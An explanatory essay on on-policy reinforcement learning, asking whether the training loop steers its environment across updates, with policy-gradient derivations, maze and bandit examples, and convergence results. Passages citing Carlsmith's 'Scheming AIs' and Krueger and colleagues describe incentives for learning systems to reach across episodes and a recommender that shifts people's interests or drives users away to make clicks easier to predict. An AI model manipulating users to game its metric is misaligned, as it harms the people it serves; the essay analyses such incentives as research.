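# Whether on-policy reinforcement learning steers its environment through the policy it trains

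## The learner, the policy and the question

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score called reward. The program acts, its surroundings change, and a reward follows. A learning procedure then adjusts the program to make actions that preceded high rewards more likely. Engineers have used it to train robots, programs that play Go and video games, and more recently chatbots and coding assistants.

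In on-policy reinforcement learning, the program learns only from behaviour that its current version has just produced. Each update changes what the program does next, and therefore the data for the next update. So we can ask about the program that training produces, or we can ask whether the whole loop of acting and updating pushes the world toward states that yield more reward.

### A mouse in a maze

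A program controls a simulated mouse in a small maze with cheese in the far corner. At each step it receives the *state*, a description of the situation, which here is just the square the mouse is on. (Strictly, a state is a complete description, while an *observation* may be partial. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening page of its introduction to reinforcement learning, explains the distinction and notes that the usual notation blurs it.) The program then chooses an *action*, which is a move up, down, left or right. After each action it receives a *reward*, a single number, such as 1 on the step that reaches the cheese and 0 on every other step.

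A *trajectory* is one sequence of states, actions and rewards. An *episode* is one run through the maze. After each episode, a *reset* puts the mouse back at the start and fresh cheese in the corner. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, cheese on the twelfth move contributes 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, and cheese on the sixth move contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The short route therefore has the higher return, although both routes end at the same cheese. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto mention a simpler way to favor short routes, which is to give a robot a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes its maze.

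Sutton and Barto define each episode as beginning independently of how the last one ended. If the mouse gnaws a hole in a wall, the reset mends the wall. A simulator can meet that definition exactly, but a website's users are not reset between episodes, so the effects of one episode can carry over into the next.

The *policy* is the function that maps what the program observes to probabilities of actions. For a small maze it can be a table with four probabilities for each square. For anything bigger it is usually a neural network, and the numbers that fix its behaviour are its *parameters*, written θ. Given a policy π with parameters θ, the probability of a trajectory τ is a product:

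P(τ | θ) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states, π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy picks action aₜ in state sₜ, and the last factor is the maze's own rule for what happens next. The goal of training is to find the θ with the highest expected return over trajectories drawn this way.

An on-policy method might run a hundred episodes with the current table, adjust the table, discard those episodes and run a hundred more. Off-policy methods can also learn from old data or from data that another policy produced.

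### What people mean by "agent"

Writers on reinforcement learning use "agent" for at least three things. One is the *frozen policy*, the table of probabilities after the updates have stopped. Another is the *learner*, the procedure that takes in trajectories and changes the table. A third is the *training loop*, the learner and policy together, acting, receiving reward and updating in turn.

The frozen policy, the learner and the training loop behave differently when the cheese is moved to a different corner. The frozen policy, whose only input is the mouse's square, keeps sending the mouse to the old corner for as long as it runs. The learner by itself does nothing because it cannot move the mouse. The training loop also sends the mouse to the old corner at first, but if the policy still explores enough to find the cheese occasionally, its probabilities shift and the mouse eventually heads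 for the new corner. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases a formal definition of agency on this sort of adaptation. Under that definition, the training process is an agent, while the frozen policy in general is not.

Textbooks mostly use "agent" to mean the whole learning system. Sutton and Barto define the agent as the "learner and decision maker", and their opening chapter, *Introduction*, treats the policy as one element of the agent that can be altered on the basis of reward. Poole and Mackworth, in their textbook's chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe an agent that learns what to do from its own experience. An MIT course slide, *A General Model of Learning Agents* (2004), divides the agent into a performance element, which selects the actions, and a learning element, which improves the system.

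Sutton and Barto also give the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. That includes the computation of reward, even if it happens inside the same robot. They add that the boundary can be drawn in different places for different purposes. By their rule, θ lies inside the training loop, which constantly rewrites it, whereas a frozen policy cannot change its own parameters.

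People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, more often mean the trained network, because it is what a company ships and what might turn out to have goals of its own. The two meanings are easy to confuse. OpenAI notes that people often say "policy" instead of "agent", because the policy is in effect the agent's brain, and gives the example "The policy is trying to maximize reward." That sentence nearly restates the purpose of reinforcement learning if "policy" means the learning system, but if it means the trained network, the sentence is a substantive claim about what that network computes, and it could well be false.

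Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, has urged people for this reason to call trained networks "policies" rather than "agents". He objects that calling a policy an agent assumes it plans toward a goal, when it might instead be a bundle of reflexes. One has to look at how it computes its actions to find out. Researchers were already calling policies agents by 1995, long before anyone trained large neural networks this way, so they did not choose the word after studying how such networks work. Turner does list some reasons to suspect that reinforcement learning produces goal-directed policies, including that on-policy training lets a policy's present behaviour shape its future training data. He rates that reason as weak evidence and calls his own thoughts about it vague.

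The advice has two drawbacks. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, the policy network guides a search through possible moves, so "policy" could mean the network alone or the network plus the search. The second drawback is more relevant here. If "policy" is the only term available, the training loop, where the feedback happens, has no name.

The question is harder to settle because reinforcement learning theory has no standard model of an agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has a standard mathematical model only of the environment. It also criticises treating learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats every agent as implicitly searching over a set of policies, and formally distinguishes agents that search forever from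 those that eventually stop. In these terms, a frozen policy is the result of a search that has stopped.

In practice the search often stops and starts. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, describes the usual cycle, in which a fixed policy gets worse as the world changes until its performance crosses a threshold set by human experts and another round of training begins. Although the policy is fixed over a single afternoon, over a year the system looks much more like a training loop that includes people.

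*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent more abstractly, as any function from the whole history of interaction to probabilities over the next action. If rewards count among the observations, the training loop fits this definition, because its next action depends on everything that has gone into θ so far. The frozen mouse policy also fits, as a function that ignores all of the history except the current square. Since both systems count as agents, one still has to say which one is meant.

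### Steering within an episode and across updates

*Steering* is narrower than influence. It means moving the world in a direction that depends on what raises reward, and that would change if the world or the reward changed. A draught that blows the mouse toward the cheese influences where the mouse ends up, but it doesn't steer the mouse, because it would blow the same way if the cheese were moved.

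*Steering within an episode* means reaching rewarded states through actions that the learner credits with their later consequences. Suppose the mouse has to walk four squares away from the cheese to get round a wall. Those four moves earn no immediate reward. A learner that credited each action only with its immediate reward would not learn to favour them, but one that also credits them with the cheese at the end can. Sutton and Barto name trial and error and delayed reward as the two most important distinguishing features of reinforcement learning. Nobody seriously disputes that training loops can steer in this sense.

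A frozen policy can also do some of this. If its input includes the cheese's position, it may steer the mouse to the cheese wherever it is. But if the reward changes from cheese to water, the frozen policy will keep steering the mouse to the cheese, whereas a training loop would eventually steer it to the water.

*Steering across updates* means changing the environment now so that later versions of the policy receive more reward. Suppose the reset returns the mouse to the start but leaves the walls as they are, and the learner updates after every episode. The way round takes twelve moves. Gnawing through a thin wall makes the trip sixteen moves, but it leaves a hole that lets every later trip take six. With the same discount as before, the gnawing episode has a return of about 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary route, but each later episode can have a return of 0.59. If the mouse uses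 the hole on later trips, gnawing gives a higher total return by the end of the second episode, and the lead grows with each episode after that.

If the mouse gnaws by accident, that is just influence. The training loop would be steering across updates if it came to favour gnawing *because* the hole helps later policies, and if it would stop favouring gnawing once the resets began to repair the wall.

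Real systems can also change their environments. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what people will click. It can raise its score by predicting better, or by making recommendations that change people's interests or drive some people away, until the remaining clicks are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learning system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. They call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise performance, and *hidden* if the learner behaves as though the incentive were not there. In the maze that stays gnawed, the incentive to gnaw is present by construction, but a particular learner may not respond to it.

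This is why skill within an episode is such weak evidence of steering across updates. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith warns that people tend to apply the word "episode" to whatever unit seems natural, such as a game or a conversation with a user. But incentives depend on the stretch of time whose consequences training actually responds to, which may differ from that unit. In his example, an agent can each day take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. Whether training will favour the gift depends on the algorithm, not on whether each day is called an episode.

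A negative result needs the same care. If a mouse trained in a maze with perfect resets shows no sign of investing in later episodes, that is uninformative because it had nothing to invest in. Abram Demski's essay *IID vs Myopia* distinguishes a learner whose episodes are truly independent, which has no need to find strategies that reach across episodes because they bring no benefit, from a *myopic* learner, which passes up such strategies even when they would improve its results. Telling the two apart requires a maze where something carries over from one episode to the next. Even there, a learner whose updates never credit the hole might belong to a larger process that keeps whichever learners have the best late results, and that process could still favour gnawing.

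### The puzzle

The learner directly changes only the policy's parameters, θ. These set the probabilities of the mouse's moves, which determine which squares it visits and which walls it gnaws. The learner then computes the next θ from those visits and their rewards, which are the only data on-policy training uses. The learner therefore acts on the world through the policy it trains, and the open question is whether it steers the world or only influences it.

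The learner controls only one factor in the trajectory formula, π_θ. The starting distribution and the maze's rules are assumed fixed. That assumption holds with perfect resets. In the maze that stays gnawed, however, the rules at episode fifty depend on what the forty-nine earlier policies did, and the formula has no term for that dependence.

This seems to bear on a well-known claim by Turner. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, written as TurnTrout, argues that policies trained by common methods, chiefly those that adjust θ to raise expected return, will not come to value reward primarily for its own sake. Reward reinforces the computations that led to it, such as those that take the mouse to the cheese, but this does not automatically create a goal of obtaining reward. The essayist Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement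 learning algorithms, according to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*.

If the training loop pursues reward in the world, then reward is some system's target, and the trained network is that system's means of acting. This counts against Turner only if what holds of the loop also holds of the policy. Counting a loop that never gnaws the wall in his favour requires the same premise. The moved cheese gives some reason to doubt it, because a loop that follows the cheese from corner to corner can leave behind, once the updates stop, a table that always leads to one corner, whether or not anything is there.

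## How one update changes the next batch of data

The mouse picks each move at random from the probabilities in its table, so it could take any of a great many routes through the maze. Its expected return J(θ) is the average return over all of those routes, each weighted by its probability under the current policy:

J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ | θ) R(τ)

R(τ) is the return of trajectory τ. Policy-gradient methods move θ in the direction that raises J fastest. A given route earns the same return whichever policy produced it, so R(τ) does not depend on θ. Only the probabilities do. Writing ∇ for the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, we get

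∇J(θ) = Σ_τ ∇P(τ | θ) R(τ)

### From returns to an update

This sum runs over every possible route, which is far too many to add up. The learner can't estimate it by averaging over a few episodes either, because ∇P(τ | θ) is not a probability and can even be negative. A standard piece of calculus gets round this. The slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P, so ∇P = P ∇log P, and therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ | θ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ | θ)

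Each route is again weighted by its own probability. When the mouse runs episodes, it takes each route with that probability, so the average of R(τ) ∇log P(τ | θ) over the episodes estimates the gradient.

Taking the logarithm also turns the product in the trajectory formula into a sum:

log P(τ | θ) = log ρ₀(s₀) + Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Only the middle sum depends on θ. The starting distribution and the transition probabilities therefore have zero slope, and they drop out:

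∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

E is the average over trajectories from the current policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the same derivation for language models, where the actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer.

So the learner doesn't need a map of the maze. The walls determine which routes reach the cheese and how long those routes take, but they affect every update only through the episodes the mouse runs.

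REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In modern notation, the learner runs an episode and then applies

θ ← θ + α Σₜ (Gₜ − b) ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α is the step size and Gₜ is the sum of rewards from step t onward. The sum leaves out earlier rewards because an action cannot change them. The baseline b might be the average return so far. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy, and leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action chosen. The learner makes each action more likely if the rewards that followed added up to more than the baseline, and less likely if they added up to less.

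A more general result, the policy gradient theorem, is due to Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*:

∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a)

The weight d(s) reflects how often the policy visits state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and following the current policy afterwards. Sutton and colleagues stress that the formula contains no derivative of d, so nobody has to work out how a change of policy shifts the mix of states. The gradient still accounts for the policy's influence on which states come up, because Q(s, a) includes the rewards available in the states that action a leads to. The formula is exact for an environment with fixed rules.

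### Two arms

A *bandit* is a problem with actions and rewards but no states to move between. Its actions are called arms, after the slot machine. Suppose there are two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. The policy is a *softmax*, which turns the arms' *logits*, one number per arm, into probabilities. With two arms, the probabilities depend only on u, the good arm's logit minus the bad arm's, and the chance of pulling the good arm is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The expected reward is also p, and its slope with respect to u is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.01.

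A pull of the good arm earns 1, and the slope of its log-probability with respect to u is 1 − p, so REINFORCE without a baseline adds α(1 − p) to u. A pull of the bad arm earns 0 and leaves u unchanged. Since the policy pulls the good arm with probability p, the average update is αp(1 − p). The factor 1 − p shrinks as the policy learns to pull the good arm more often. The factor p appears because the learner can reinforce the good arm only when the policy pulls it.

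Here are three average updates with α = 2, from two different starting points:

| | Start at p = 0.50: good pulls per 100 | Gradient | Start at p = 0.10: good pulls per 100 | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any update | 50 | 0.250 | 10 | 0.090 |
| After one | 62 | 0.235 | 12 | 0.104 |
| After two | 73 | 0.199 | 14 | 0.121 |
| After three | 80 | 0.162 | 17 | 0.143 |

Starting from 0.50, each update yields more good pulls but a smaller gradient, because there is less left to gain. Starting from 0.10, good pulls and the gradient both grow. In this simplest form of on-policy feedback, the extra good pulls make the next update larger, which yields still more good pulls.

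The same feedback makes learning slow when p starts low. At p = 0.01, a batch of 100 pulls has a 37% chance of containing no good pulls, which makes the update zero. Even if every update equalled the average, p would need more than fifty steps to get from 0.01 to 0.5. If a teacher labelled the right arm every time, the gradient would be 1 − p and p would reach 0.5 in three steps.

In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) traced the extra factor of p to the policy generating its own data. They studied a bandit with two situations, each with a different correct action, and a policy with a shared parameter that pushed toward the same action in both. Learning the correct action for one situation could then lower the probability of the correct action in the other, where the gradient nearly vanished too. About 20% of on-policy runs that started from low performance went through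 a period when the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. With eight situations, the learning curves showed a series of plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues trained on uniformly random actions or used supervised learning. They also disappeared without the shared parameter, so the policy's effect on its own data was not enough to cause them.

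No pull in these bandits changes what an arm pays. Each update changes the data only by changing what the policy does. (If the worse arm paid something too, lucky early pulls could reinforce it, and a loop can settle on a worse arm that way.)

Developers of language models mostly use more elaborate policy gradients. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) can take several gradient steps on each batch before collecting another, and Lambert says one to four is typical. It weights each sample by the ratio of the action's new probability to its probability when the policy took it, and clips this ratio so that a sample cannot keep pushing it past a set limit. With a limit of 20%, a batch collected at p = 0.5 cannot push p any higher once p passes 0.6. PPO also trains a second network to predict returns, which it uses as a baseline.

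Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops that second network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the bandit, with a large group, this division changes the average gradient from p(1 − p) to its square root. At p = 0.01, the gradient rises from about 0.01 to about 0.1, although a group with no good pull still produces no gradient. So PPO and GRPO change how far each batch moves the policy, but they don't credit an action with anything that happens in later batches.

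### A crumb or the cheese

The bandit's actions have no later consequences, so let the mouse start an episode at a fork. On the left is a crumb worth 0.2, and beyond it a dead end with nothing in it. The passage on the right is empty, but the next move along it reaches the cheese, worth 1. Write q for the probability of turning right and γ for the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the earlier examples. The expected return is qγ + (1 − q) × 0.2, and its slope with respect to the logit difference is

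q(1 − q)(γ − 0.2)

At q = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the slope is 0.175, and one update with α = 2 raises q from 0.50 to about 0.59. With γ = 0, the slope is −0.05, and the same update lowers q to about 0.475. The cheese is in the same place in both cases, and the mouse still eats it on roughly half its trips, but with γ = 0 the learner gives the right turn no credit for cheese the mouse reaches one move later.

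If the cheese is instead in the dead end, behind the crumb, then with γ = 0.9 turning left is worth 1.1 and turning right is worth 0. The slope becomes −0.275, and the updates train the mouse to turn left. This is steering within an episode because the updates changed direction when the environment changed.

The credit for the right turn also depends on how well the policy behaves afterwards. If the cheese is back in the right-hand passage but reaching it takes one more correct choice, which the current policy makes with probability c, the slope is q(1 − q)(0.9c − 0.2). This is negative when c is below about 0.22, so the mouse learns to take the crumb and then gets less practice at the last choice. If c still rises above that threshold, the slope becomes positive. Q(s, a) is the expected return from an action *under the current policy*, so improving one part of the policy can reverse the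 gradient on another.

Lambert notes that people training language models from human feedback usually set the discount factor γ to 1, because they are optimizing the whole answer rather than individual tokens. Methods without a value network typically give every token in an answer the same credit. A reward for how an answer ends therefore credits its first word in full but gives no credit to the previous answer.

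### The omitted term

Everything that these updates credit lies inside one trajectory. To see what they leave out, imagine training for just two batches, with the aim of getting the highest total return over both. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters in the two batches, and let e₁ and e₂ describe anything about the environment that persists from one batch to the next. In the maze that nobody repairs, e could be the probability that the wall has a hole in it. The slope of the total with respect to θ₁ is

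∂J(θ₁, e₁)/∂θ₁ + [∂J(θ₂, e₂)/∂θ₂ × dθ₂/dθ₁] + [∂J(θ₂, e₂)/∂e₂ × de₂/dθ₁]

The policy gradient is only the term ∂J(θ₁, e₁)/∂θ₁. The bracket containing dθ₂/dθ₁ covers how the current policy affects the next one, partly by generating the data for the update between them. The bracket containing de₂/dθ₁ covers lasting changes to the environment. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO estimate neither bracket, although some methods do differentiate through later updates.

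In the two-armed bandit, the omission is harmless. At p = 0.10 with α = 2, the policy gradient is 0.090 and the bracket containing dθ₂/dθ₁ is about 0.119. Most of the 0.119 comes from a higher u carrying over into the next batch, and about an eighth comes from a higher p making the next update bigger. The gradient and the bracket are both positive and the arms never change, so a learner that counted both would move further in the same direction.

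In the gnawed maze, the trip on which the mouse gnaws the hole returns 0.206, against 0.314 for the ordinary route. The policy gradient makes gnawing less likely because of this loss of 0.108. But the next trip returns 0.590 if the mouse uses the hole, and counting that one later trip turns the loss into a net gain of about 0.17.

The learner receives the 0.590 in a later episode and credits it to the moves in that episode, such as walking through the hole. So if the mouse gnaws through by accident, training will reinforce using the hole but not making holes.

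Whether REINFORCE favours gnawing depends on where the trajectory ends. Suppose an episode consisted of two trips, with a reward of −1 for every move and no discounting. Gnawing would take 16 + 6 = 22 moves in total, and the ordinary route 12 + 12 = 24. The hole's benefit would then fall inside the trajectory, so plain REINFORCE would favour gnawing. The algebra is the same in both cases, but the programmer included more of the future in the return in one than in the other.

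Williams wrote that expected reward is a fixed function of the network's weights only if the environment draws its inputs and rewards from distributions that don't change over time, with each input independent of the others. Otherwise, expected reward may also depend on the time and the system's history. The unrepaired maze breaks that condition, because the same table of probabilities has a different expected return before and after someone makes a hole. Each REINFORCE update still estimates the best direction for the maze as it stands, but nothing in the update favours leaving the maze in a better state for the next batch.

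### Which kinds of training can change their own data

In any kind of training, an update changes the next gradient because the gradient depends on θ, but it changes the next batch of data only if the data also depends on θ.

| Setting | Where the next batch comes from | Can an update change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised learning on a fixed dataset | The same stored examples | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Stored trajectories, usually from other policies | No |
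| Online off-policy learning with a replay buffer | A mixture of the current policy's recent experience and its predecessors' | Yes, gradually |
| On-policy learning | The current policy's own trajectories | Yes, at once |

Whether training can affect its own data depends on whether learning is online or offline. Textbook definitions, such as those in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), instead separate on-policy from off-policy methods by which policy collected the data, and off-policy methods can be either online or offline.

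In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) described how a policy can feed back into its own training data. If the best-looking action is to move left, samples from the left-hand side dominate the training data, and if the best-looking action then switches to the right, the data switch too. They warned that such loops could leave the parameters stuck or make them diverge. To avoid this, they trained DQN, a network that learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen, on random samples from a store of past experience called a replay buffer.

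DQN's replay buffer held the most recent million frames, and the learner sampled from it uniformly, which spread the training data over many past versions of the policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the oldest entries may come from a policy very different from the current one. But DQN still played the games itself, so the buffer delayed and diluted the policy's effect on its training data without removing it. After the policy changed, its new behaviour made up a tenth of the buffer after 100,000 frames and all of it after a million.

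The best evidence that acting matters comes from an experiment in which two learners trained on the same data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) paired an active learner, which played Atari games and trained on the results, with a passive learner, which trained on the same batches in the same order but never chose an action during training. The design was based on a 1963 psychology experiment in which two young animals saw the same scenes, but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision. The two networks had the same design and differed only in their random starting weights. The passive learner generally failed to learn adequately from data that was good enough for the active learner. After 100 million steps, the two learners preferred different actions in more than 75% of the situations in the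 data, on average across 57 games.

In a second version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained a learner for part of its budget, then froze a copy and used the copy to generate data. The original kept training on that data. The two started with identical weights, so at the split the data was about as on-policy as it could be. Even so, the original's performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games.

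The proposed explanation is that a network can wrongly assign a high value to an action that is rare in the data. An active learner then tries the action, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. A passive learner, which trains on the active learner's data, keeps the wrong estimate. Consistent with this, passive learners did better when the active policy took more random actions. A larger buffer mostly only slowed their decline, and giving them the active learner's learning targets helped only slightly.

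All of these learners were versions of DQN or close relatives, and therefore off-policy, yet whether a learner acted made a very large difference. This shows that an acting learner's data depend on its parameters in a way that substantially changes what it learns. It isn't evidence of steering across updates, because the result is about fixing mistakes and Atari games reset.

Work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varied how often the model that generates the answers received the latest weights: after every update (fully online), after every 5, 10 or 100 updates (semi-online), or never (offline). It tested these schedules with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and included fully online GRPO for comparison. *Property-driven Protein Inverse Folding With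 Multi-Objective Preference Alignment* (2026) relies on the finding that semi-online training works as well as fully online training.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) suggests that delay matters more. It describes a periodic method that collects 400 batches of human choices between answers, trains a new model on all the data so far, and uses that model to generate the next answers. Refreshing the model this way is known to work better than never refreshing it, and the improvement grows as the period gets shorter. The two papers' findings on delay may differ because their methods do, since the periodic method retrains from its starting point each time. Neither paper gives reason to think that the benefit depends on every sample coming from the latest policy.

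Using strictly on-policy data still matters for the plain policy gradient, because its formula averages over the current policy's trajectories and old samples would bias the estimate without a correction. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe having to deploy each new version of a coding model to its users before they could compute the next update. However, the bias concerns the accuracy of the update, and a replay method that avoids it can affect its own future data just as surely.

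An update can change the next batch of data only if the policy that acts depends on the parameters being trained. Collecting data online isn't enough. If the mouse explores by flipping coins while the learner trains a separate table from its runs, new data arrive every day, but no update affects them. Even when the acting policy does depend on the trained parameters, an update may change only the policy's own behaviour. In ordinary training from human feedback, the prompts come from a dataset, so an update changes the answers in the next batch, but the model's answers don't affect which prompts come next.

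## When the training loop settles on less reward than it could get

A mouse that gnaws walls changes the maze for later policies, and the policy gradient doesn't account for that effect. A bandit with fixed rewards is a simpler test because pulling an arm doesn't change the rewards from any arm. The loop only has to find the best arm and keep pulling it, and a system that pursued reward competently should recover from a few unlucky pulls at the start. Some training loops do recover, though it can take a very long time, and others have a real chance of never recovering.

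### An unlucky start

In a variant of the earlier two-armed bandit, the worse arm gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 0. The policy starts at p = 0.5, and the learner updates after every pull with α = 2 and no baseline. A pull of the good arm adds 2(1 − p) to u, the good arm's logit minus the worse arm's. A pull of the worse arm subtracts p, because REINFORCE without a baseline makes any positively rewarded action more likely. On average u rises by p(1 − p) per pull, so the expected update always makes the good arm more likely.

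Individual runs can still shift toward the worse arm. In 22% of runs, the first three pulls all land on the worse arm, which lowers p from 0.50 to 0.24. The policy then pulls the better arm less often, so the learner gets less of the evidence that would correct the mistake. Training is therefore path-dependent, meaning that two runs with the same arms and starting policy can end up with different policies because of the order of their early samples. More generally, if a policy never samples a behaviour, for whatever reason, the learner can't reinforce it.

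### Faster methods can get stuck for good

The *natural policy gradient* rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. In a softmax bandit, it adds α(r − b)/π(a) to the logit of the arm just pulled, where r is the reward, b the baseline and π(a) the arm's probability. With α = 0.5 and no baseline, the first bad pull in the example has the same effect as before. But u now rises by 0.25 on average whatever p is, so learning no longer slows when p is small. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) proves that with exact gradients, the natural method's shortfall in reward shrinks exponentially, while the plain method's shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

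With sampled gradients, that average is misleading. At p = 0.001, one pull in a thousand hits the good arm and adds 500 to u, while each of the others subtracts about 0.25. A run that misses the rare good pull gets only the subtractions. The table follows runs that have pulled nothing but the worse arm so far:

| Pulls so far | Plain: runs still without a good pull | Plain: chance the next pull is good | Natural: runs still without a good pull | Natural: chance the next pull is good |
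| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.6% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 7.7% | about 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% | 7.7% | about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ |

So about one natural-gradient run in thirteen never pulls the good arm at all.

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found this failure in a bandit whose arms paid 1 and 0. They used a baseline of −1, so even a reward of 0 counted as a success. They did 100 runs of 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and the share that settled on the arm paying 0 rose from 5% to 14% to 22% as the step size increased. They attribute this to on-policy sampling, because a bad update makes the policy worse and the worse policy then produces worse updates. They also proved convergence to the best arm when a separate policy chooses the arms and the updates are corrected for the difference, provided that no arm's chance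 of selection falls as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps.

Mei and colleagues turned this into a general criterion. The *committal rate* measures how quickly a policy's probability of choosing any other arm would shrink if it sampled the same arm forever. A rate of 1 means the probability shrinks like 1/t, and a rate of 2 means it shrinks like 1/t². They proved that a method with a committal rate above 1 on any worse arm has some chance of missing the best arm permanently. The cutoff is at 1 because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so another arm is certain to come up eventually. If the chances shrink exponentially, their sum is finite and another arm may never come up. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, and the natural gradient's rate is infinite.

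The proof assumes a single state and positive rewards without noise, so the failures come entirely from the policy's sampling. A low committal rate isn't enough for success, since a learner that never updates has a rate of 0. Mei and colleagues also argue that their theory explains why results vary so much across random seeds for popular methods such as PPO, which people often interpret as a form of natural gradient. This is plausible, but their theorems cover the natural gradient and not PPO, which uses clipping and a value network.

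### The baseline changes what the policy commits to

A baseline doesn't change the average update, so textbooks present it mainly as a way to reduce noise. But it also determines which individual pulls the learner reinforces. If the baseline in the example above were the policy's average reward, which always lies between 0.5 and 1, pulling the worse arm would make the policy less likely to pull it again.

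This works less neatly with more arms. Chung and colleagues built a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and started the policy with probabilities of roughly 0.6%, 12% and 88%. The average reward at the start is about 0.09, so the 0.7 arm is far better than average. They ran the natural gradient 15 times with each of several baselines. Two of these, 0.5 above and 0.5 below the baseline that minimises noise, give equally noisy gradients. All 15 runs with the higher baseline headed for the best arm, but some runs with the lower baseline settled on the 0.7 arm, as did some with the minimum-noise baseline. Chung and colleagues proved that in such a bandit the minimum-noise baseline can fail to lead the policy to the best arm, while a noisier baseline, set between the best and second-best rewards, leads it there with probability 1.

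*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that using the average reward as the baseline also makes the natural gradient converge to the best policy, at a rate of 1/t. The noise of the gradient stays unbounded, but the updates become less aggressive. In the three-armed bandit, for instance, once the policy pulls the 0.7 arm almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.7, so further pulls barely reinforce that arm.

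Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a small world of four rooms, where two nearby goals gave rewards of 0.3 and 0.6 and the farthest gave 1. Over 50 runs per baseline, policies trained with lower baselines became nearly deterministic sooner and often got stuck at a poor return. With the lowest baseline, the policy ended up unable to reach any goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines got better returns, although they didn't fully converge to the best policy either.

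### Plain policy gradient recovers, sometimes very slowly

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proved in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* that plain softmax policy gradient reaches the best arm with probability 1 if the step size is small enough, even when rewards are noisy. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends this to any constant step size, provided no two arms have the same average reward.

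The proof first shows that a run can't eventually pull only one arm. If it did, every other arm's logit would stay finite, and so would the chosen arm's, because the factor 1 − π(a) shrinks its updates as it becomes dominant. But a softmax over finite logits gives every arm a fixed minimum probability, so the policy would pull the others again. A further argument rules out cycling forever among inferior arms. This result is consistent with the natural-gradient failures, because the natural gradient divides by the arm's probability and so loses the factor that shrinks the updates.

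However, getting close to the best achievable reward can take a very long time. *Small steps no more* describes simulations of a four-armed bandit, with ten runs of a million pulls at each step size. At step sizes of 1 and 10, every run got very close to the best achievable reward. At 100, one of the ten runs was still far from it at the end, and at 1,000, three were.

A better measure for a finite run is *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, found a sharp threshold for two arms. If the step size is slightly below the gap between the arms' average rewards, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of pulls. If it is above the gap, regret can grow like a power of the number of pulls, and at twice a small gap it can grow about as fast as their square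 root. Setting the step size safely therefore requires knowing roughly how large the gap is, which is part of what the learner is supposed to find out. Baudry and colleagues also describe most of their simulated runs as either successes or failures, and in the failures the learner still neglects the best arm when the run ends.

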